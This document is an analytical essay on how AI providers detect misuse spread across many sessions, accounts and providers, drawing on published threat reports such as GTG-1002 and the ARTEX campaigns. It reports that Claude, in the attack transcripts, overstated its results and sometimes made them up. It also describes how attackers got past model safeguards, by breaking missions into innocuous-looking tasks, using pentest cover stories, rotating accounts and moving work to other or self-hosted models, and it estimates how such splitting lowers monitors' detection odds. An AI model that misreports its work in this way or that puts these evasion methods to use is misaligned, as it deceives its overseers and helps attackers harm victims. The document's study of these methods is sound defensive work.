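Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002, a group that built Claude Code into its attack framework, is the fullest public account of a harmful operation split into ordinary-looking tasks. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

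A human operator started each campaign by entering a target. The framework then ran Claude against several targets in parallel, with a separate context for each. The framework's orchestration logic recorded the state of each attack, decided when to start the next phase and combined results from many sessions. Claude received the tasks as routine technical requests from people who claimed to be security firm employees testing defences.

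People still made the main decisions, such as whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently. Anthropic based this estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, but doesn't explain the calculation.

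It is less clear how much of the plan passed through the model. Anthropic says Claude divided the attacks into tasks for subagents, but also that the framework's own logic managed the phases and the results. Both could be true if the framework ran the campaign and Claude divided the work within each phase.

Anthropic also says Claude carried out the tasks without seeing their wider malicious purpose. That is plausible for an early task such as listing the services on a network, but less plausible for the later ones, in which Claude sorted stolen data by its intelligence value and documented the whole attack. A monitor that read one of those later sessions would have had much more evidence of that purpose.

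According to Anthropic, the cover story gave the group enough time to launch its campaign, but "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic saw as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen information.

Both features also occur in legitimate work. In the library migration, 12 sessions that each sent a request every six seconds would together send two per second. They would also read much more code than they changed. Anthropic must therefore have used other evidence to establish that the activity was an attack.

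Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data involved. Banning each account immediately limits the harm it can do, but can also warn the operator before the provider has found the others.

The bans came too late to protect some victims, because closing a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams after the first break-ins.

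The investigators also couldn't assume that Claude's reports in the transcripts were accurate. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. A provider that counted victims from these reports could count too many.

### What the GTG-1002 report leaves out

Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions or accounts the group used, when it first used Claude for the operation, or how long the first alert took to appear. The ten days are the length of the investigation, and the group could have been active for days or months before it began.

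Anthropic also doesn't say whether the first alert came from a classifier, a review of one account or a comparison of several. It says it banned multiple accounts but doesn't explain how it connected them. The case shows that Anthropic could detect a split-up mission, but not which level of monitoring detected it. Afterwards, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began developing early detection for autonomous attacks and new ways to investigate distributed operations.

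Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised the report for containing no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that organisations can look for in their own systems. The criticism is fair, because without indicators, companies could not use the report to check whether they were among the 30 targets, and outsiders could not confirm the attack.

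Indicators such as a list of the group's servers would have helped defenders, but they would not have answered the questions about monitoring, including how many sessions Anthropic had processed before it noticed anything.

MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue, dates the operation to September 2025 and lists the techniques involved. It follows Anthropic's account closely and doesn't appear to add new evidence, so it doesn't seem to independently confirm that account.

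Anthropic's September 2026 report includes indicators for several operations. One operation also has some outside support because, according to Anthropic, Microsoft had already published a report on a method used by GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group that worked through Claude Code workflows.

### Saved memory as evidence

Some operators use a saved file to continue a mission across sessions, and the file reaches the provider just as a shared progress file does.

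Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes how a criminal Anthropic calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

The criminal put standing instructions in `CLAUDE.md`, a file that gave Claude Code the same context in every interaction. In it, the criminal claimed that the work was security testing under official support contracts. The file also contained detailed attack methods and rules for prioritizing targets, so each session included both the cover story and evidence against it.

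Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to the case. After banning the accounts, it began building a classifier and another detection method so that its standard enforcement process would catch similar activity. This suggests that the existing process had not caught such activity reliably. Outsiders can't judge how obvious the warning signs were, because the `CLAUDE.md` in the report is a simulation.

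GTG-10007, an espionage operation in Anthropic's September 2026 report, saved much more. Its Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations. They worked on several things in parallel, including break-ins, reconnaissance of foreign governments and a search for flaws in security products. A lead agent divided some of the work among many subagents, and 13 other agents collected material unattended on a schedule.

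The operators saved target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each attack and standing instructions so a new session could resume a campaign partway through. A reviewer who opened a session with these records loaded could see much of the campaign at once.

Anthropic evidently saw some of these records, since it describes what they contained. But it doesn't say how many sessions loaded them, or whether the records led investigators to the operation or only helped them understand it afterward.

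A saved file provided clearer evidence in an influence operation that Anthropic calls GTG-84002. A single user kept a master file that gave Claude the same mission across hundreds of sessions, to weaken the Muslim Brotherhood around the world. The file named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended recipients of the work, which was part of the evidence linking the operation to the country's government.

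Shared files can also help connect accounts. In another operation, aligned with an Iranian opposition group, the users' accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. But the users worked through a shared agent platform that kept long-term memory files, and Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace. With this setup, the people producing content in such operations didn't need to know one another.

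GTG-20006 similarly exposed its plans through the reusable instructions that drove its workflows. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The actor used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data, so Anthropic could describe the whole operation. By then, the actor had taken hundreds of gigabytes of data, including more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

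These cases probably make saved memory look more common among harmful operators than it is, because operators who keep the plan out of their sessions are harder to find and to report on in detail.

Press summaries can also make the operations sound more successful or better understood than the original reports do. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure includes organisations that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance. CyberScoop attributes the search for security flaws to two Chinese undergraduates, whereas Anthropic says only that two of the operators were undergraduates.

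### Thefts that took hours

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to release it. Anthropic disrupted several clusters of activity by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and tracks these clusters together as GTG-50014. In one cluster, the attackers broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another, they stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

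The affiliates had their own tools and ways of working. Anthropic treated them as parts of one operation because their approaches and goals were similar, which is weaker evidence than a shared payment card or memory file.

Some of the thefts were very fast:

- At one software company, the operators went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.
- In another case, they turned a single stolen token into full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours.
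- In a third, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

A provider that reviewed each account's activity once a week could identify these operators but might be too late to stop the thefts. Even if a monitor had flagged the second attack after an hour, someone would have had only about two hours to understand the flag and act on it. Late detection can still prevent later attacks, since the same thieves used one victim's API key for about three weeks.

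Anthropic banned the accounts and contacted victims, but doesn't say what first alerted it or how long the clusters had been active. At least one operator carelessly exposed a server's address and the credentials for several messaging bots. Anthropic doesn't say whether these mistakes helped its investigators.

### Finding influence operations from their output

Influence operations are easier for outsiders to investigate because their articles and social media posts are public. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine such operations. Two of the investigations began with outside tips, and Anthropic credits two more to its "internal detections." It attributes the other five to its own investigations without saying what prompted them. It gives even less information about how its main hacking cases began.

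One of the tips concerned GTG-04001, a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic who produced pro-Russian material for a local radio station, which broadcast it daily. The tip came from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, which independently confirmed who was involved.

The operation was hard to find even though it was not spread over many accounts (Anthropic removed only one). Most of the content looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, and the user had done most of the planning before opening Claude. Some requests were more revealing. For example, the user had Claude write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to Russia and told it to insert anti-French talking points into stories. Anthropic had access to these requests but still needed the tip to find the operation.

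In the GTG-54002 case, Anthropic found about 70 fake news websites that seemed independent but shared a hosting setup, which allowed investigators to connect them to a single operator account. Anthropic traced the operation to a French advertising agency. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another.

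Anthropic says it disrupted this network early, before it built a real audience, but by then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards. If investigators noticed the matching articles on the day they appeared, at least 11 weeks passed before the ban. Anthropic's wording is unclear on this point, though, and they may have found the articles later.

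A third operation, GTG-54006, was closer to the example of one operator with 12 accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. A program called `fake_news_3.py` requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions from Claude. Anthropic doesn't explain how it linked the accounts, but such a regular format would have been a useful clue.

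### OpenAI's cases

OpenAI's October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* explains that much suspicious activity falls into a grey zone, where the same request could be innocent or harmful. OpenAI says it therefore looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

One group of Korean-speaking users divided its work among accounts, each with a narrow purpose such as setting up VPN servers or adapting browser extensions for another browser. Viewed alone, any one of these accounts might have seemed to belong to a developer with an ordinary project. Many of the accounts were active during the same short periods, and the work overlapped with a campaign described by the security company Trellix.

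OpenAI banned the accounts but doesn't say how many there were or whether it noticed them before or after reading Trellix's report. The users' language, working hours and subjects were consistent with those of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI couldn't confirm who they were. It also found no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in that campaign.

A Russian-speaking malware developer used a few accounts and repeatedly returned to the same code across conversations. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for separate components and probably assembled them elsewhere. In a third case, OpenAI had an unusually direct clue because someone had registered an account with an e-mail address reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

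OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, contains several operations that used more than one account:

- **Trolling Stone** defended an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina. Some accounts wrote articles and others wrote comments to post beneath them. The users were in several countries, but two of them asked ChatGPT for help with instructions for running the operation, so part of the plan reached OpenAI.
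- **Date Bait** was a romance scam run from Cambodia. Its staff used ChatGPT accounts, while an automated chatbot used OpenAI's models through the API. OpenAI had to connect activity on two of its products to see the whole scheme.
- **Fish Food** supplied posts to a Russian propaganda network. From a single prompt, one account produced seven posts, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. It couldn't confirm how the posts got there.

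In two other cases, OpenAI saw a small part of a larger operation through a single account. It investigated No Bell, which published pro-Russian articles in Africa, after a lead from Meta. The account's user also appeared to be using Google's Gemini for images.

The other account belonged to someone linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. Investigators then found matching hashtags and images online, which supported the status report.

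The user's reports described an effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI couldn't verify all of this, and it would have seen very little if the user had edited the reports with a different program.

Anthropic learned about a weapons test in a similar way. A group in Yemen used several Claude instances to develop rocket guidance software, splitting the work among sessions to conceal its purpose. Within hours of a test launch that apparently failed, the group asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic might not have heard about the test if it had succeeded.

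### The cases compared

In this table, "not stated" means that the provider's report doesn't give the information.

| Operation | First known signal | What the provider linked | Duration | What the provider could not see or confirm | Action | Did the actor return? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GTG-1002 | Sustained activity | Several accounts, number not stated | Not stated. The investigation took ten days | Activity outside Claude | Bans, warnings to affected organisations, improved classifiers | Not stated |
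| August 2025 extortion | Not stated | One criminal's accounts, number not stated | At least a month | Not stated | Bans, work on a new classifier | Not stated |
| GTG-20006 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Disruption, new safeguards | Not stated |
| GTG-10007 | Not stated | Accounts of several operators, number not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Bans, extra monitoring | Not stated |
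| ShinyHunters affiliates | Not stated | Several clusters of accounts | Not stated. One stolen key was in use for about three weeks | Whether some of the operators' claims were true | Bans, help for victims | Not stated |
| GTG-04001 | Outside tip | One account and the organisation behind it | Not stated | Most of the planning | Account removed, new detection | Not stated |
| GTG-54002 | Matching articles on several websites | About 70 websites and one account | From mid-2025, end not stated | Who paid for the content | Ban, new detection | Not stated |
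| GTG-54006 | Internal investigation, trigger not stated | 29 accounts | Not stated | Which channels published all the content | Bans, new detection | Not stated, but Anthropic expected new accounts |
| Korean-speaking group (OpenAI) | Not stated | A cluster of accounts, number not stated | Not stated | Who the users were | Bans | Not stated |
| Stop News (OpenAI) | Not stated | New accounts and an operation from 2024 | Not stated | Which other companies' video tools it used | Bans | Yes, after the 2024 disruption |
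| Chinese campaign against Takaichi (OpenAI) | Not stated | One account and matching posts online | At least two weeks | Most of the wider operation | Refusal, later a ban | Not stated |
| No Bell (OpenAI) | Lead from Meta | One account and several Facebook pages | Not stated | Not stated | Ban. Meta removed the pages | Not stated |

The providers don't identify the first signal in seven of the 12 cases. They also rarely say what happened after a ban, which makes it hard to tell whether the ban stopped the operator or only interrupted their work.

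Stop News, a Russian influence operation, is an exception. OpenAI disrupted it in 2024 and by October 2025 had found it using new accounts to write for the same fake news sites. The operator behind the chikungunya platform regained access to Claude within days.

A ban may also do little to stop an operator elsewhere. After OpenAI banned the accounts behind a Chinese influence operation, journalists in the Philippines found that some of the operation's X accounts were still active.

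Banned operators can also move to another provider, and companies sometimes recognise them by sharing information. OpenAI used Anthropic's public reporting to connect one of Anthropic's cases to an actor that OpenAI had banned the year before. Anthropic later found a political campaign in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about a user who had returned to OpenAI's service.

### Why the reports don't give a detection rate

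These cases show that providers can find operations spread over many sessions, and sometimes over many accounts. In several cases, the provider acted only after serious harm had occurred. Like the study of 832 banned accounts, these cases leave out operations that nobody noticed, so they don't show how often monitoring succeeds.

Providers also publish only a selection of the cases they find. Anthropic says its September 2026 examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

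A provider also has an interest in presenting its monitoring as effective. Anthropic does disclose failures, including sessions in which Claude complied with surveillance requests and a ban that an operator quickly got around. These disclosures make its accounts more credible, but they don't show how many similar failures Anthropic missed.

Outside tips offer one way to estimate the missing number. Suppose that in one year, outsiders independently discover 20 harmful operations on a provider's service, and the provider already knew about eight of them. This suggests that it detects about 8/20, or 40%, of such operations. If it found 50 operations altogether, the estimated total is

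50 / 0.4 = 125

and the provider missed about 75.

The estimate assumes that outsiders are as likely to find the operations the provider missed as the ones it caught. But a careless operator may attract the attention of both outsiders and the provider, which would make the provider's detection rate look too high. The method would also work better for propaganda, which outsiders can see, than for the 60 server checks, which may leave no public trace. Still, the estimate would be more informative than a list of successes. Providers mention individual tips in their reports but don't say how many concerned operations they were already investigating.

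The reports contain even less about innocent customers. One of the few clues comes from the case of a Russian freelance team that used Claude to develop software for military drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, possibly all correctly, but eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. The report leaves out how many unrelated customers Anthropic investigated before it found the right accounts, and whether it banned any of them by mistake.

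### Figures that outsiders would need

To judge how well monitoring works, outsiders would need the following for each operation:

- the number of sessions and accounts, and how many of them a detector had flagged before the investigation began
- the dates of the first known activity, the first flag, the first human review and the first and last bans
- whether the first signal came from a single session, a whole account, a link between accounts or an outside tip
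- how the operator reached the model, for example through the official agent, a third-party harness, a cloud platform or a reseller relay
- how much of the confirmed harm happened before the first flag, between the flag and the ban, and after the ban
- whether the operator came back, how soon, and how the provider recognised it

They would also need totals for the whole service:

- the number of accounts that staff investigated, cleared and banned, and the number of bans the provider later reversed
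- the number of operations reported by outsiders, and how many of these the provider already knew about
- the results of test missions run from ordinary-looking accounts, including the ones that nobody noticed

The GTG-1002 report would be much more useful with dates for the group's first request, the first flag and the first human review. Without them, readers can't tell whether detection or review was slow. Anthropic would mainly need faster reviews if a flag came an hour after the first request and a person reviewed it three weeks later, but it would need better detectors if there was no flag for three weeks.

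Providers have some reason to keep these details private. An operator who knew that reviews usually began after the third flag could stop after the second. But yearly totals would reveal little about any one detector, and a provider could let an independent auditor check the more sensitive figures without publishing them.

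## When part of the work runs on other models

So far, the operator has sent all 60 server checks to one company. But an orchestrator that writes a separate prompt for each task can also choose a different model for each, and if the models come from different providers, each provider receives only part of the mission.

### Forty tasks, fifteen and five

An orchestrator can use several models if each task in its list has one more entry, with the model's name, the address for requests and a credential. Harnesses such as OpenCode already support many providers, so little else has to change. The address can also be the operator's own machine if it runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download.

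Companies have ordinary reasons to do this. The company replacing its old library might send 40 simple services to a cheap model and 15 difficult ones to a better model from another provider. It might keep the last 5, which handle payment secrets, on its own hardware. Suppose the operator of the harmful server checks divides them in the same way:

| Where the checks run | Sessions | What the company behind the model sees |
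| :- | :- | :- |
| First provider | 40 | The prompts, tool output and account details for 40 servers |
| Second provider | 15 | The same for 15 other servers |
| Open-weight model on the operator's machine | 5 | Nothing, because the developer has no connection to the downloaded copy |

Neither provider can tell that it has only part of the mission unless something it receives reveals this. If the orchestrator numbers its tasks and puts the numbers in the prompts, the first provider sees numbers up to 60 with some missing. If the operator asks the second provider's model to write a report on all the results, that provider receives the whole list.

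Suppose each provider uses the two-flag rule with the same 5% detection rate, and the operator has one account with each. The first provider has a 60% chance of catching its share and the second has a 17% chance. The chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 0.67

compared with 81% when one provider has all 60 sessions. The loss is modest because 40 sessions still give a detector plenty to work with. The investigation suffers more. If only the first provider notices, it can ban the account and warn 40 server owners, but the other 20 checks continue and it doesn't know whom else to warn.

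The calculation also assumes that the operator divides the tasks at random. If the operator kept the most revealing tasks on the local machine, both providers' detectors would be less likely to flag the remaining sessions.

### ARTEX

Between September and November 2026, several groups of attackers used ARTEX, an open-source harness that works with whichever model the operator connects. A developer using the pseudonym Autumn-27 published it in July for authorised security testing. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains that the operator enters a target and an objective, and that a planner agent breaks the objective into tasks. Worker agents carry out the tasks with security tools, and ARTEX records their findings and progress in a shared graph.

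Because the planner is an agent, the company serving its model presumably receives the objective and the list of tasks. A company that serves only the workers' models would see much less.

Artex's developer stopped releasing public versions in October, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). By then, other people had copies. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks*, an article from the cloud security company Wiz, count hundreds of modified versions and warn that the attacks came from unrelated operators. The models used in one case therefore don't indicate which models were used in another.

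The attacks on South Korean banks were the first to attract wide attention. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports breaches at seven or more financial institutions that exposed the data of at least 68,000 people. Later in October, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) described how a group it calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX in an attack through ConnectWise, a company that makes IT management software.

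The security company CrowdStrike then reported on Vapor Panda, a group it links to China. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the group targeted more than 200 organisations, and a single ARTEX controller attacked entities in at least 14 countries over 11 days. Wiz also tracked a campaign it named ARTEX-Harvester and tied it with varying confidence to activity at more than a dozen organisations.

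The evidence about models is uneven:

| Case | Models identified | How the operator reached them |
| :- | :- | :- |
| South Korean banks | DeepSeek v4.1-flash for ARTEX, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for additional Claude Code sessions | DeepSeek probably through a reseller. Not established for the others |
| Storm-0940 | Not established | Not established |
| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM" | Not established |
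| ARTEX-Harvester | Not established | Not established |

The Korean details come from CrowdStrike, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). The phrase about a second commercial model is from CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026).

At least some of the attacker's Claude Code sessions in the Korean attacks ran on other companies' models, and it isn't clear whether Claude itself served any of the sessions. Headlines mentioned "Claude agents", but Claude Code is a harness that can run models other than Claude.

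A separate case from July raises the same problem. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* describes the work as split "between two AI models", with Claude Code running commands and DeepSeek-v4-pro planning the attacks. If DeepSeek was the only model behind Claude Code, Anthropic would have received none of the prompts. Claude Code's blocklist check might still have sent Anthropic the names of websites the agent opened.

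### When there is no account to ban

Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, argues that the best-known successes against AI misuse all depended on a provider that could turn the model off. He writes that this control "only exists while the attacker chooses to be a customer". When attackers run open-weight models themselves, no provider can suspend their accounts or examine how they use the models.

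That is correct for the five local server checks, but the ARTEX cases are weak evidence that attackers have already made this move. Vehent says "the ARTEX operators" ran DeepSeek v4.1-flash with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, but he is applying findings from Korea to everyone who used the tool. Even in Korea, the attacker probably bought access to DeepSeek through a reseller. Using an open-weight model on someone else's server still involves an account, and the reseller could have read the prompts and cut the attacker off.

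Vehent's better example comes from Google, which saw a China-linked group install open-weight models inside cloud environments it had broken into. No AI provider receives the prompts, but the models run on machines the victim rents, where the victim and the cloud company could notice them.

Bans also deny attackers any advantage a stronger hosted model would give them, though how much that matters depends on the attack. Vehent points out that the ARTEX campaigns used familiar techniques, such as trying common passwords on many accounts, and didn't need the most capable models.

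### The attacker who relied on DeepSeek

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese-speaking attacker who had set up models from US providers with strict safeguards and one from a provider that complied. The attacker ran DeepSeek through Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, and gave it orders through the messaging app Telegram. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* dates the research to 30 July 2026.

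*When Coding Agents Attack*, a blog post for Codex users, gives more of Unit 42's findings. The campaign covered more than 460 internet-connected systems. In one session from May, the attacker supplied only the initial task, and the agent chose targets, looked for published attack code and attempted break-ins.

The attacker had also configured Claude Code and Codex. The recovered Claude Code history contained three sessions, which only tested the connection. Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations, but OpenAI told it that "provider-side safeguards refused requests that violated their policies". After further attempts, OpenAI's systems flagged and disabled an account that the company believes is linked to the campaign.

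The blog post calls this the "starkest real-world validation" of provider-side safeguards. OpenAI's statement supports the narrower claim that its safeguards refused some requests and led to a ban. It doesn't give the number of requests, their content or how long the account remained active. The post also concludes that the attacker used neither Claude Code nor Codex for offensive operations. For Codex, that conclusion relies on missing logs, and the refusals suggest that someone at least tried to use it that way.

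The evidence about Claude is even weaker. Three connection tests don't show that a safeguard stopped anything, since the attacker may have preferred DeepSeek, perhaps because it was cheaper or easier to reach from China.

The campaign continued on DeepSeek, where OpenAI could not see it. A less favourable reading is therefore that the safeguards only moved the activity elsewhere. But nothing in OpenAI's quoted statement shows that the refusals came before the attacker chose DeepSeek, so they may not have caused the move. The attacker used DeepSeek's own API, so DeepSeek received the prompts and the results, though it is unknown whether anyone there examined them.

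The outcome for the victims also depended on what DeepSeek contributed. Unit 42 says the agent did the searching but attributes the confirmed damage to manual exploitation. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the attacker tried and failed to exploit one flaw with DeepSeek. If a stronger model would have succeeded, OpenAI's refusals may have prevented some break-ins even though the campaign continued.

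So both readings can be partly right. The safeguards kept OpenAI's models from helping with at least some of the work, but they didn't protect the organisations that the attacker broke into by other means.

### What targets and cloud companies can see

A target can observe an attack without knowing which model is behind it. If one operator uses three models against the same bank, the bank's logs contain all the traffic that reaches it. The 60 server checks are harder to notice from the targets' logs, because each server's owner sees only one check.

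The Korean attacks used well-formed requests to services built to answer them. According to Vehent, no single request looked unusual, but the banks' traffic contained a combination of weak signals. For example, one session would touch an unusual number of customer records, or the same kind of query would arrive from many addresses at once. Investigators faced much the same problem as a provider judging an account from many ordinary sessions.

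In the ARTEX-Harvester campaign, the attackers' agents put words such as "pentest" in the names of the things they created and numbered their tasks. The numbers kept increasing from one victim to the next, which helped Wiz link the attacks. They were an accidental mission identifier that the victims' security company could see regardless of which provider served the model. The campaign's network addresses were much less useful because almost every request came through a different one, with more than 220 used against a single target.

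Cloud companies can compare many targets at once. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft's figures for Storm-0940: more than 2,250 tenants (separate customer environments) and 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute. If the attempts were spread evenly, each tenant would receive about 1.3 per minute, which a single customer could easily overlook.

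Seeing the pattern didn't always give Microsoft's customers enough time to respond. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that most of the targeting failed, but in several cases the attackers gained privileged access within three hours.

Google is unusual in that it provides a model, runs a cloud and investigates break-ins at other companies. SecurityBrief US describes a case from Google's September 2026 research in which an intruder entered a victim's cloud environment, switched on AI services and requested more graphics hardware. A cloud company can see those changes even if it never reads a prompt. Google disabled accounts connected with several campaigns and used what it learned to improve its models' safeguards.

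According to Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), Google described attackers in September as only beginning to move from simple prompting to agents. By 16 November, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were increasingly deploying autonomous multi-agent systems. That report covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini, so its evidence extends beyond what Google sees as a provider.

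Logs from a target or a cloud company rarely show which model an attacker used. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which the attacker said during negotiations that the attack had used frontier models and specialised agent frameworks. An attacker might say this to frighten a victim into paying, and because the claim doesn't name a model, no particular provider would know from it to check its records.

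### What operators leave exposed

The best evidence about models has come from the operators' own files. CrowdStrike found Claude Code histories and ARTEX settings in open folders on the Korean attacker's infrastructure, and recovered agent transcripts from Vapor Panda's controller. In the DeepSeek case, the agent was carrying out an order when it started a web server in the attacker's home folder, which exposed target lists, session logs and passwords for AI services.

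These files can contain information that no provider has, including the full list of tasks and the results from every model. An ARTEX controller's shared graph would be especially useful. McCarthy and Ramati say that ARTEX originally left its control page open to the internet by default, and that many operators never secured it.

But this evidence depends on carelessness, so like the providers' own reports, it can't show how often attackers combine models or which combinations are most common.

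### Sharing findings between companies

If the two providers could combine their flags for the 55 hosted server checks, the two-flag rule would catch the mission about 77% of the time, up from 67%. They would first have to discover that the two accounts belong to the same operator. Comparing lists of targets wouldn't help, because each server appears in only one provider's records. They would need something that appears in both providers' records, such as the same payment card, and a careful operator might leave nothing like that.

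Providers can share information more easily once one of them has found its part of the work. That provider could send the operator's standard prompt to the second, which could search its own records for it. Neither would need to hand over innocent customers' work.

Companies already exchange some findings. OpenAI gave Anthropic the tip about the Kenyan political campaign, and Okta reported a reseller relay to several companies whose services it used. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The public can't tell from such announcements how many accounts the companies have found this way.

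Security companies also warn governments. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), a report from the security company Hunt.io, says the company notified the affected countries' cyber emergency teams before publishing and marked the findings TLP:AMBER, a label that limits how widely recipients may pass them on. Early warning gives victims time to respond, but a provider outside the restricted group may not learn of the case until publication.

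The law generally makes it easier to share technical signs of an attack than customers' conversations. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that exchange cyber threat indicators if they first remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act originally ran until September 2025, so its protection since then has depended on Congress extending it. Because it concerns cybersecurity, it also leaves out much of the biological research and propaganda that providers investigate.

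In Europe, a network address or an account name can be personal data, so data minimisation applies to sharing it as well as storing it. Sending the operator's standard prompt is easier to justify than sending a month of transcripts. Contracts with business customers may restrict sharing further. A provider that keeps no transcripts under zero data retention has little content to share.

Competition law is less of an obstacle to sharing indicators than to acting on them together. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among rival providers to refuse the same customers would be riskier, because companies could use it to shut out a competitor or a reseller they disliked. Having each provider check the evidence and decide for itself also reduces the chance that one mistaken flag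 will cut an innocent customer off from every major model.

None of this sharing would reveal the five checks that ran on the operator's own machine. If the owner of one of those five servers later reported a break-in, neither provider would find the server in its records, although both had served the operator.
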